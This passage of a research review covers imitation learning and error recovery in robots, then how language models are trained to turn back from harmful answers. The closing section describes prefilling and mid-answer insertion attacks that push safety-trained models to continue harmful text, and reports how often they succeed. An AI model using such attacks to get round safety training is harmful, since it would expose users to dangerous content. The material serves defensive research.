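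The theorem covers any training method that learns only from expert data and produces a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every situation. Such methods can't avoid the problem by using the same recordings more cleverly. They include reinforcement learning on fixed recordings, even when the learner knows the cost function. If the machine may be unstable without the expert, the factor can reach 2^T, and the proof of this needs no restriction on the policy.

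These are worst cases, and many robots may be far from them. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions. But when Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of the difficult kind, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. An engineer who chose a version of the policy by testing on recordings would have picked a worse one. On long runs, random steering beat all the learned policies because the system's stability kept the random nudges from accumulating.

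Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the machine stable and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual course. The recordings then show how the expert corrects deviations in every direction that matters, so carts A and B no longer look the same.

### Committing to a sequence, or adding noise

Two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth in error without training on the learner's own errors. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse both and identify where each works.

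Action chunking means issuing actions in blocks. On a stable machine, small deviations shrink while a block runs, because the policy isn't reacting to them and so cannot amplify them. If the blocks are long enough, the total error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's recordings, however long the task is. The block length needed depends only logarithmically on how stable the machine is and how sharply the policy reacts, so fairly short blocks can be enough. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would keep the machine steady if the machine behaved as the policy's predictions imply. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure that.

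They tested the idea on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer blocks of actions sharply improved the success rate, but training the policy to predict longer blocks made much less difference. This suggests that the gain came from carrying out the actions without reacting, not from what the network learned by predicting them. The arm received target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved it there, which made the combined system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stabilizing control, executing actions in blocks failed badly.

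For machines that may be unstable, changing the policy isn't enough, and the demonstrations have to change. Like DART, Zhang and colleagues' method adds random noise to the expert's commands but records the commands the expert intended. If the expert behaves smoothly and keeps the machine stable, the error in use is at most proportional to T times the error on these recordings.

Unlike DART's disturbances, the noise isn't matched to the learner's expected mistakes. It doesn't need to be, because the noise and a policy's errors both reach the machine through its controls. Both therefore push the machine furthest in the directions where deviations grow fastest, and those directions get the most training data. On HalfCheetah, training on data collected in a single round with fixed noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART, though neither the noise nor the data collection depended on the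 learner's behavior.

Recording the intended command was essential. With large disturbances (about 0.4 on a control scale from −1 to 1), a policy trained on the noisy commands failed badly, while one trained on the intended commands improved. Keeping some undisturbed demonstrations also helps, because noise shifts the expert's average course and disturbed drives alone give the learner too few examples of the normal course.

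These experiments separate the effect of recovery data from that of learner errors unusually clearly, and the recovery data seem to account for most of the benefit. Data collection can still cause harm, because someone has to let software jolt a machine off course. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. The experiments don't show how much repeated rounds with the learner would add.

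### What action sequences do for real robots

Stability is only part of why chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations, and compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at each step, based on an image from several steps earlier.

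The delayed policies did as well as chunking or better on average. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so the usual explanation, that chunking leaves fewer decisions in which errors can compound, cannot account for this result. Past images less than 18 steps old also predicted human actions better than the current image did, and images ten steps old predicted them best. Lazzati and colleagues take this as evidence that the demonstrators themselves acted with a delay. They also find that relying on past observations reduces compounding error.

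On some other tasks, a fixed delay did not capture the whole benefit of chunking, and Lazzati and colleagues identify a further cause. A policy that outputs 20 actions at once has learned to choose an action from the current image or from any one of the previous 19. It therefore behaves like 20 slightly different policies, whose varied errors make the combination more robust. When the researchers ran a chunking policy one action at a time, with a randomly chosen delay, it matched ordinary chunking in all their simulated and real settings. Training several delayed policies and combining them did even better in many of those settings.

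This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because chunking still helped in their arm experiment, where the expert was a program that responded to the current state with no human delay. The two studies show different mechanisms, and how much each contributes probably varies by robot. Both methods have the same safety drawback. A cart that acts on an old image, or finishes a block of actions before looking again, will brake late for a child who runs onto the path.

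### When the learner cannot represent the expert

More demonstrations cannot teach a policy behavior that it is unable to express. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* pointed to this problem more than to a shortage of data, and the paper examines a common cause of it. In a simulator, the expert can see everything, including exact positions and speeds, while the learner gets only a few camera images. Two situations that call for different actions may then look the same to the learner.

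The study measures the problem as an ideal observer's uncertainty about the true situation after seeing everything the learner has seen. If the most likely situation has probability 0.999, the uncertainty is 0.001. When success is scored from 0 to 1, a learner can imitate the expert with a shortfall of at most twice the sum of these uncertainties over all steps. An uncertainty of 0.001 at each step therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. This is only an upper limit, but it shows how the harm from a poor match can accumulate over time even with unlimited data.

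Randomness in the machine's movements makes this worse, because past images are then a poorer guide to the present. In simulated walking and running tasks, copying the all-seeing expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as the researchers added motor noise. The copying methods included DAgger, so practice under correction doesn't remove the difficulty. One remedy was to train the expert with extra motor noise. Sometimes this expert was easier to imitate and produced a better student than one trained for the exact test conditions. An all-seeing expert also doesn't need to look around, so its demonstrations may never show a learner how to gather missing information.

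Sometimes the learner doesn't need to reproduce the expert's choices. Suppose the expert passes trees on the left or right by some complicated habit, although either side is equally good. A small network might fail to learn the habit but easily learn that both sides are safe. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, build a method on this difference. They use the expert's value function, which gives the expected outcome if the machine takes a certain action and the expert then takes over. Expressed as a penalty Q, it turns the driver-swapping argument behind recoverability into an exact equation:

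$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\big[Q_t(s,\pi)-Q_t(s,\pi^*)\big]$$

At each step, the learner's loss is only how much worse its action is than the expert's, so a different but equally good action adds nothing. The learner doesn't know Q because it never sees any penalties. The method, OVI, therefore looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate for Q that its network can represent. If the true Q is among the candidates, the policy does nearly as well as the expert under the true Q too. OVI trains the policy one step at a time, like Ross and Bagnell's remedy from 2010, because the earlier steps determine which situations come up later.

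The equation averages over situations that the learner reaches, so OVI has to query the expert about those situations. Viano and colleagues prove that this interaction is necessary. If we know only that the learner can represent the value function, any method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs more data as the number of situations or the complexity of the expert's possible policies grows. Some popular value-based methods can fail even with unlimited recordings.

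In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues made the learner's network smaller than the expert's. OVI beat cloning, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, and its advantage was greatest when the learner was much smaller. The experiments test practice and value estimates in combination, since neither gave the same result alone. However, the proven guarantee can require many questions to the expert. With the range of total rewards fixed, doubling the task's length multiplies the bound on the number of questions by 32, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16.

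The table lists these conditions. Correct examples are "enough" if a policy trained only on them comes close to the expert's performance, including any unsafe habits. Demonstrations with added noise count as correct examples because the recorded response is still the expert's.

| Actions | Can the learner represent the expert? | Is the machine stable? | Do correct examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
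| Discrete | Yes, with one rule for all steps | Not required | Yes. With a bounded total penalty, the number needed doesn't grow with the task's length (Foster and colleagues) |
| Discrete | Yes, but each step may need its own rule | Not required | Only with a number that grows as the square of the length in the worst case (*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*) |
| Discrete | Not its policy, but its value function | Not required | Not in general without far more data; questions about the learner's own situations can close the gap (Viano and colleagues) |
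| Continuous | Yes | Yes, even without the expert | Not always for simple policies (Simchowitz and colleagues); yes with long enough action sequences, under further assumptions (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Continuous | Yes | Only while the expert steers | Not always with ordinary demonstrations (Simchowitz and colleagues); yes with added noise, if the system is smooth (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Either | No, because it sees less than the expert | Random movement makes the problem worse | Not always; a gap can remain however many examples there are (*To Distill or Decide?*) |

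## Do robots trained on their own failures recover better?

Engineers usually judge a training method by whether the robot succeeds more often afterwards, but a robot that succeeds more often from an ordinary start may be making fewer errors rather than recovering from them better. The improvement might also come from the extra training, regardless of the data used.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *FailPoint-X*. They collected one robot policy's failures in a simulator and had a person take over at those points and finish the task. They then trained copies of the policy in different ways and restarted each copy from failures that none of them had trained on. Copies that imitated the person's recoveries completed the task from about half of these failures, compared with less than a quarter for copies given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations.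 However, the copies trained on recoveries became much worse at doing the task from the beginning.

### One policy and 629 of its failures

The policy was π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Li and colleagues first trained it on 2,520 demonstrations from LIBERO-X, a collection of simulated household tasks. They used ten tasks, such as putting a book into a desk caddy or opening a drawer, at five levels of difficulty. The harder levels rearranged the scene, added unfamiliar objects or reworded the instruction.

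An attempt counted as a failure if the robot hadn't finished within one and a half times the length of the average demonstration. After screening out simulator faults and near-misses, the researchers kept 629 failures, 245 for training and 384 for testing. The robot had put an object in the wrong place in about 31% of these failures, picked up the wrong object in 30%, and knocked something over or pushed it away in 15%. Few of these errors would injure anyone, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a robot can still complete a task after a mistake.

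The start of a failure is often hard to pinpoint, so an annotator marked an interval from the earliest frame at which the failure might have started to the frame by which it had certainly happened. For each training failure, software picked ten random frames in the interval and restored the simulator to those states. A human operator then finished the task using a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller with a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. Because software chose when the operator took over, the data don't depend on the operator's sense of timing, as they do in human-gated DAgger.

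The operator succeeded in 89% of attempts and repeated the others. This produced 2,400 recoveries, typically about 16 seconds long, of which 2,320 went into training. The work took 14 hours of steering and more than five hours of marking intervals.

Every trained copy started from the same policy and received 12,134 updates, so the number of updates cannot explain differences between them. One copy trained only on the original demonstrations, another only on the recoveries, and a third on both equally. A fourth trained on the recoveries and the robot's failed attempts, using a learned estimate of which actions were promising.

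In the test, the simulator restored the midpoint of each held-out failure, and each copy had three tries of 60 simulated seconds. The main comparison used the 240 failures from the three easier levels. The table also gives success from normal starts on all five levels under two time limits.

| Further training | Recovery from held-out failures | Normal starts, 60 seconds | Normal starts, strict limit |
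|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, equally mixed | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Recoveries and failed attempts, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

A copy of the original policy trained to imitate recoveries had a recovery rate 29.4 percentage points higher than a copy trained further on demonstrations, with a 95% interval from 17 to 45 points. The further training on demonstrations barely changed the recovery rate. The gap was largest for the 154 failures from which the original policy never recovered in three tries. The copy trained on recoveries succeeded in 47% of its tries at these, compared with 4% for the copy trained on demonstrations.

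The gains varied greatly between tasks. Recovery improved by 74 points when the robot had to stand two books upright on a shelf, but did not improve at all in two of the ten tasks. Recovery from collisions and dropped objects improved the most over the original policy, while recovery from an unclosed drawer got slightly worse.

This is strong evidence that the policy learned something from the recoveries that it didn't learn from ordinary demonstrations. It doesn't establish which feature of the recoveries mattered, because they contained both unfamiliar situations and new corrective actions. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether a policy learns more from its own failures than from another policy's, or whether spending the same hours recording new demonstrations would have helped as much. All the results come from simulation, with one policy, one operator and one training run per method.

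In this test, a robot recovered if it completed the original task. It could have bumped into something else along the way, so the 29-point gain doesn't show that the robots caused less harm.

### Adding the failed attempts

The value-based copy was meant to use what the robot did wrong before a recovery, which cloning recoveries does not. It learned to estimate how promising each situation and action was from a score of +1 at the end of a successful recovery and −1 at a failure. Training then sampled actions more often if their estimated value was higher than expected for their situation.

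This copy recovered 53.5% of the time, 1.5 percentage points more than plain cloning, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.2 to +5.1. The experiment therefore didn't establish a further gain, but it didn't show that failures are useless either, because ten tasks are too few to detect a small benefit reliably.

The learned estimate also gave actions leading into a failure more weight on average (5.63) than recovery actions (1.54), the reverse of what Li and colleagues intended. Recovery actions still supplied about 95% of the training samples because they were far more numerous. In an exploratory comparison, a version of this learner that saw no failed attempts had a recovery rate 4.6 points lower, which hints that the failures were useful. The main result is about this particular method, and other ways of using failures may work better.

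### The loss of ordinary skill

The copy trained only on recoveries succeeded 14.0% of the time from normal starts, compared with 43.9% for the original policy, a loss of 30.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the loss to 16.5 points but also somewhat lowered the recovery rate.

The benefit of mixing depends heavily on the time limit. Li and colleagues had planned to judge normal starts by a stricter rule, which required the robot to finish within 1.1 times the average demonstration length, but they adopted the 60-second limit after seeing some of the results. Under the stricter rule, the mixed copy succeeded 2.7% of the time and the recovery-only copy 0.5%, which reduced the advantage of mixing to 2.3 points, from 13.5 under the 60-second limit.

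This is partly because the robot had learned to move slowly. The SpaceMouse could command at most a quarter of the arm's full range of movement per step, a limit that the people who recorded the original demonstrations with virtual-reality controllers often exceeded. The policy trained on recoveries imitated the SpaceMouse's smaller movements along with the corrections. When it succeeded from a normal start, it typically took 1.77 times as long as a demonstration, while the original policy took about as long as the demonstrators.

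Slowness may not explain the whole loss. The recovery-only copy ran out of time on 73.5% of normal starts, and the recordings don't show how many of those attempts were merely slow and how many were stuck. Recoveries also begin partway through a task, so training on them gives little practice at starting one.

The two explanations have different implications for safety. A slow arm may hit things less hard, and missing a deadline is often harmless. But if the robot has forgotten how to do the task, it will make errors more often, and a better recovery rate may not make up for that. An engineer could keep both policies and switch to the recovery policy after an error, but the robot would need a reliable way to detect errors.

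Training on recoveries doesn't always reduce a robot's ordinary skill. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, used an AI agent as the teacher. The agent took control of a simulated arm near a failure, wrote short programs to correct the problem, and checked the camera images after each movement. Another model graded the agent's actions, and only the useful stretches went into training. These made up about 4% of the training examples, and the rest came from the original demonstrations.

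After 2,000 further updates, the policy with recovery data succeeded in 88 of 100 ordinary starts, compared with 78 for a copy that continued on demonstrations alone. It succeeded in 18 starts where the copy failed, and failed in eight where the copy succeeded. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive. In a similar comparison on another task, a smaller policy improved from 102 to 112 successes in 130 starts. Zhang measured success from ordinary starts, so we can't tell from these results whether the robot recovered more often or made fewer errors.

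Zhang's policy may have kept its ordinary skill because a much smaller share of its training data showed recoveries, but the two studies also used different teachers, tasks and policies. Engineers should test both ordinary skill and recovery, because a good result on one can hide a loss in the other.

### Learning from takeovers and unaided attempts

Li and colleagues collected one fixed set of failures. Physical Intelligence built a method that can repeat the cycle on real robots, which it published in November 2025 as *π*0.6*. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*₀.₆*, presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems the following July. The method, called Recap, works in these steps:

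1. Train the policy on demonstrations. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the task at hand.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. An expert watches some attempts and takes over to correct mistakes. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Train a second network, called a value function, to estimate from the camera images and instruction how far the robot is from success.
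4. Use changes in that estimate to label each action as better or worse than expected. Actions during a human takeover always get the better label.
5. Train the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input. Then start again from step 2 if needed.
6. When the robot is working, give the policy the "better" label every time, so that it produces the kind of action that earned that label.

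The value function makes step 4 possible. Each time step costs one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty at the end. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go. To judge an action, Recap looks 50 steps ahead. If the attempt doesn't end in that time, the action's advantage is

$$A_t=-50+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

where *oₜ* is what the robot observes at step *t*. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If the later prediction is 380, A is −30. (In practice, Physical Intelligence rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

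Data counts as better than expected if A exceeds a threshold, which the engineers choose for each task. Usually about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts exceeded it. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% did.

Changes in value help to identify mistakes whose effects appear later. In an example from the company's account of *π*0.6*, a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it into the machine. The output of a good value function drops when the robot takes the bad grip, so training can discourage the grip as well as the failed insertion.

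The labels also let the policy train on bad actions without learning to repeat them, as it would if it simply cloned its own attempts. The network learns what good and bad actions look like, and the input at run time selects the good ones. Recap doesn't evaluate the expert's actions during takeovers in the same way, because it assumes that the expert always acts well. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that experts' corrections vary in quality. It uses takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and relies on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements such as speed.

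### What the robots gained

The main baseline was the same kind of policy, trained on demonstrations of the task but not yet on the robot's own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises if the robot works faster or fails less often.

| Task and time limit | Data from the robot's attempts | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50%; success over 90%, having already been near its maximum |
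| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success below the 90% level of the other tasks |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success over 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after the second round, following an initial drop; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

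The T-shirt and shorts task comes closest to isolating learning from the robot's own errors. Nobody took over during those attempts, so the new information came from what the robot did and how each attempt ended. Training on these attempts mainly made an already reliable robot faster. This comparison is less clean than the one in FailPoint-X because the robot also learned from its successes, and no control copy received the same extra training on demonstrations. The larger gains on laundry and espresso came from training on both human takeovers and unaided attempts.

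Another test in *π*0.6* targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the baseline often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can remove a known error. The paper's main text attributes the result to reinforcement learning without any human takeovers, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so the robot may not have learned from its own errors alone.

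Results also depended on how training used bad attempts. On the T-shirt and shorts task, Physical Intelligence compared Recap, which uses bad actions as labelled examples, with a method that instead gives better actions more weight. With the same data, the weighting method produced a much slower policy and struggled to improve on the baseline. The value-based learner in FailPoint-X also relied on weights, so its failure to clearly beat cloning is weak evidence against Recap.

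These robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Such reliability can prevent some accidents, since failures in the espresso task included dropping the portafilter and spilling the coffee. But running out of time also counted as a failure, and it accounted for most failures in box assembly, so halving the failure rate doesn't necessarily halve the number of dangerous events. The scoring also penalizes every time step, which rewards speed, and a faster arm can do more damage if it hits someone. Anyone using the method around people would have to limit speed and force separately or include them in the score.

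### Repairing failures without a human expert

Recap can learn without human takeovers, but a failed attempt doesn't contain the action that would have worked. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software that constructs the missing correction afterwards, using models trained on videos of people handling objects.

One model predicts how a scene will change after a given movement, and another estimates how close the scene is to success. The researchers trained both on about a million samples of human video. To make human and robot actions comparable, they described each action by the wrist's position and angle and how far the hand was closed. They then adapted the models with about 400 robot attempts, collected in three hours.

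The correction method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, works through the recorded frames of a failed attempt:

1. Find a moment from a successful attempt with a similar estimated value and a similar-looking scene. If nothing is close enough, make no correction.
2. Generate several candidate movements that suit the current scene but lean towards what the policy would do in the successful one.
3. Predict the outcome of each candidate and estimate its value.
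4. Replace the failed movement in the training data with the candidate that has the best predicted outcome.

Suppose a gripper closes just beside a sock. The software might find an earlier attempt in which the gripper was correctly placed, and generate movements that shift the gripper towards the sock in the current scene. It then predicts which of them would lead to a successful grasp, so the robot doesn't have to try each one.

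Across seven real tasks on two robots, a policy trained on 25 demonstrations per task had an average success rate of 40.0%. A policy that also learned from two rounds of 20 attempts per task averaged 81.0%. During those attempts, people reset the scene and marked the outcomes but never corrected the robot.

The jump from 40% to 81% overstates the effect of the corrections because it also reflects additional attempts and training. A better comparison, on five of the tasks, held the recorded attempts and the models fixed. Training with Recap-style labels but no corrections gave 62.7% success, and adding the constructed corrections raised it to 85.3%, a gain of nearly 23 points. However, each policy had only 15 trials per task.

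Success depended heavily on the quality of the corrections. When Chen and colleagues chose the candidate corrections with the worst predicted outcomes, success fell to 48.0%, well below training without any corrections. They also returned the real robot to 30 failed states, executed a single correction each time, and then let the original policy continue. The top-ranked correction led to success in 19 cases, the middle-ranked one in 10 and the lowest-ranked one in only 1. This tests recovery directly and confirms that the models usually ranked useful corrections above bad ones.

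Usable corrections came mostly from near-successes. The researchers sorted 37 failed attempts by how far the robot had strayed when the error began:

| State when the error began | Attempts that supplied corrections | Share of frames used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Task still possible, small deviation (within about 3 cm on average) | 14 of 14 | 55% |
| Task still possible, larger deviation | 10 of 15 | 24% |
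| Task no longer possible | 3 of 8 | 18% |

The method depends on finding a similar moment in a successful attempt, and such moments become rarer as the robot strays further. It therefore works best for teaching recovery from small errors. This is useful if it stops a slightly misplaced gripper from causing a larger accident, but it helps little with large errors, which may be the most dangerous.

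About 7% of the corrections used in training (last row of the table) came from frames that passed the checks even though the scene had already changed irreversibly. No movement could have completed the task from there, so the robot was learning to carry on when it should perhaps have stopped or called for help. A score that measures only progress towards finishing the task does not reward stopping.

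## Can a language model learn to turn back from a harmful answer?

A chatbot that has started to explain how to break into a house recovers by abandoning the answer, whereas a robot that drops a sock recovers by picking it up and finishing the job. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests by having them imitate good refusals and by rewarding safe answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training mainly changes how an answer begins. The model tends to continue a harmful answer once it is past the opening words. They called this problem shallow safety alignment.

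Later methods train models on the beginnings of harmful answers so that the models learn to turn back. Training a model to imitate examples of recovery has sometimes been enough, but the broadest improvements have come from also rewarding the model when it recovers.

### Why safety training stops at the opening words

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model before safety training answered 69% of the requests harmfully, but only 2% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The untrained version had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to teach it the opening.

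That seems to be most of what safety training did. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to answer harmfully 42% of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57%. The probability of a harmful answer has two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{harmful opening})\times P(\text{harmful rest}\mid\text{harmful opening})$$

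If a model has a 0.001 chance of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 chance of finishing one it has started, it gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries and looks very safe in an ordinary test. But if an attacker supplies the opening, or an unlucky random choice of words produces it, the model has a 0.9 chance of finishing the answer.

Imitation doesn't teach a model to turn back from a harmful answer, because people who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises what would follow one. On-policy training covers only the situations that the model reaches in training, and an attacker can put the model in others, such as partway through a harmful answer.

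Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to how training adjusts a network. Imitation raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Training therefore strongly reinforces an unexpected "I cannot" at the start of a refusal, but only weakly reinforces the later words, because the model can already predict them from the opening.

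Their proof assumes that *p* gets close to 1 after the opening. In two Llama models, *p* rose sharply but only to around 0.5, so the proof exaggerates the real effect. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful. Protecting a longer opening is therefore not enough, and they recommend training models to recover at any point in an answer.

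Shallow training is also easy to undo by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. A Gemma model from Google lost hardly any safety in the same test.

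### Imitating a change of course

The simplest remedy resembles DART, in which a program disturbs the demonstration and the recording shows the correction. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, the reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal, and the model learned to produce only the refusal. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other abilities.

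After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a 40-token harmful opening 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. It also resisted two attacks that don't supply an opening, though one still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases. On a general test of answer quality, its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These figures compare the retrained model with the original, so some of the gain may come from the additional safety training itself.

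A model trained on these recovery examples is imitating synthetic text, and it made none of the errors itself. Other methods can also make training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided preference training into stages. Preference training teaches a model to favour one recorded answer over another. The staged version suppressed the text between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

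### Backtracking

A refusal that follows half a page of harmful instructions comes too late if the user has already read them. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token to a language model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, software shows the user only the part of the reply that comes after it. The earlier part stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer reply.

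The idea assumes that harm is easier to recognise once part of the answer has been written. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) later found evidence for this in models' internal states, which distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the harmful answers got longer. However, the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker in the words of the answer itself. A model may therefore carry information about the harm without acting on it.

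Zhang and colleagues started from models without previous safety training and used 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, plus 12,260 pairs from ordinary conversations. Training had two stages:

1. Imitation. The model sees a request and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learns to produce the reset token followed by the safe answer. A safety classifier checks that the beginning is already recognisably unsafe. The model doesn't learn to write the unsafe words.
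2. Preference training. The model learns to prefer an unsafe beginning, a reset and a safe answer over the full unsafe answer. To discourage needless resets, it also learns to prefer an uninterrupted safe answer over one that resets and becomes unsafe.

The control models trained on the same pairs without resets. This table gives the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
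|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no resets | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Imitation, with resets | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Imitation and preference training, no resets | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Imitation and preference training, with resets | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Imitation alone barely helped because the models hardly ever reset. After that stage, Llama reset in 0.2% of its answers to these requests and Gemma in 2.4%. After preference training, Llama reset in about 50% and Gemma in about 61%. Seeing the recovery next to the failure it replaces seems to have taught the models when to reset, although the training answers were still all recorded ones rather than the models' own.

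Some of those resets interrupted text that was already safe. On the harmful requests, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second, but the models almost never reset during ordinary use. In a harder test, the researchers sampled ten answers to each request. At least one answer was unsafe for 16% of requests with the backtracking Llama, compared with 66% for the control. The most effective attack still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of their models was adequately protected.

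### Removing only the faulty passage

Starting again is wasteful if the model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the reset with a command to delete a stated number of tokens. The model outputs the type of violation and the command, then continues from the last acceptable point. A small buffer lets the software remove the passage before the user sees it.

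The imitation stage uses 300,000 examples. The researchers take a good answer written by the model itself, insert a harmful passage where it fits the context, and train the model to delete the passage and resume the original answer. They therefore know exactly how much the model should delete and how the text should continue. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and another language model, the critic, scores them:

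| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Wrote something harmful and deleted nothing | −1 |

An answer that the model successfully repairs scores as high as one that was safe throughout, so the score does little to discourage harmful text that the model can reliably delete afterwards.

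Sel and colleagues compared the training stages on five Gemma and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters. When an attacker inserted harmful text in the middle of an answer, ordinary instruction-trained models gave harmful answers 68–81% of the time. Training models to imitate deletions reduced this to 3–6%, and adding reinforcement learning made no clear difference (3–7%). On ordinary harmful requests, models trained only by imitation gave harmful answers 14–17% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning reduced this to 1–2%. Reinforcement learning may have helped only on ordinary requests because the model makes its own errors there, whereas the inserted passages closely resemble the imitation data.

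Reinforcement learning without the deletion command helped very little: 22–25% of answers to ordinary requests were harmful, compared with 24–28% before training. When the researchers blocked the command in a model trained with the full method, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%. This result indicates that most of the benefit came from deleting harmful text, though Sel and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning stage also teaches the model to avoid writing it in the first place.

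Imitation took about 250 hours of processor time and reinforcement learning took another 550, so the extra training may account for part of the difference. The method doesn't seem to need an excellent critic, since the rate on ordinary harmful requests was still just 2–4% with a critic that judged only 82% of test answers correctly.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes, but they often don't use it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that current reasoning models rarely consider unsafe lines of thought, but when their reasoning does turn harmful, the answer tends to become more harmful.

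In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (October 2025, revised August 2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues showed that the start of a model's reasoning strongly affects its answer. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from a weak, unsafe model and had other models continue from them. A model with 32 billion parameters gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests on its own, but only 35% when it continued from the unsafe model's reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 58% to 45%, but rose to 71% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning instead.

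Their training method, counter-aligned prefilling, starts the learner on reasoning that points in the wrong direction:

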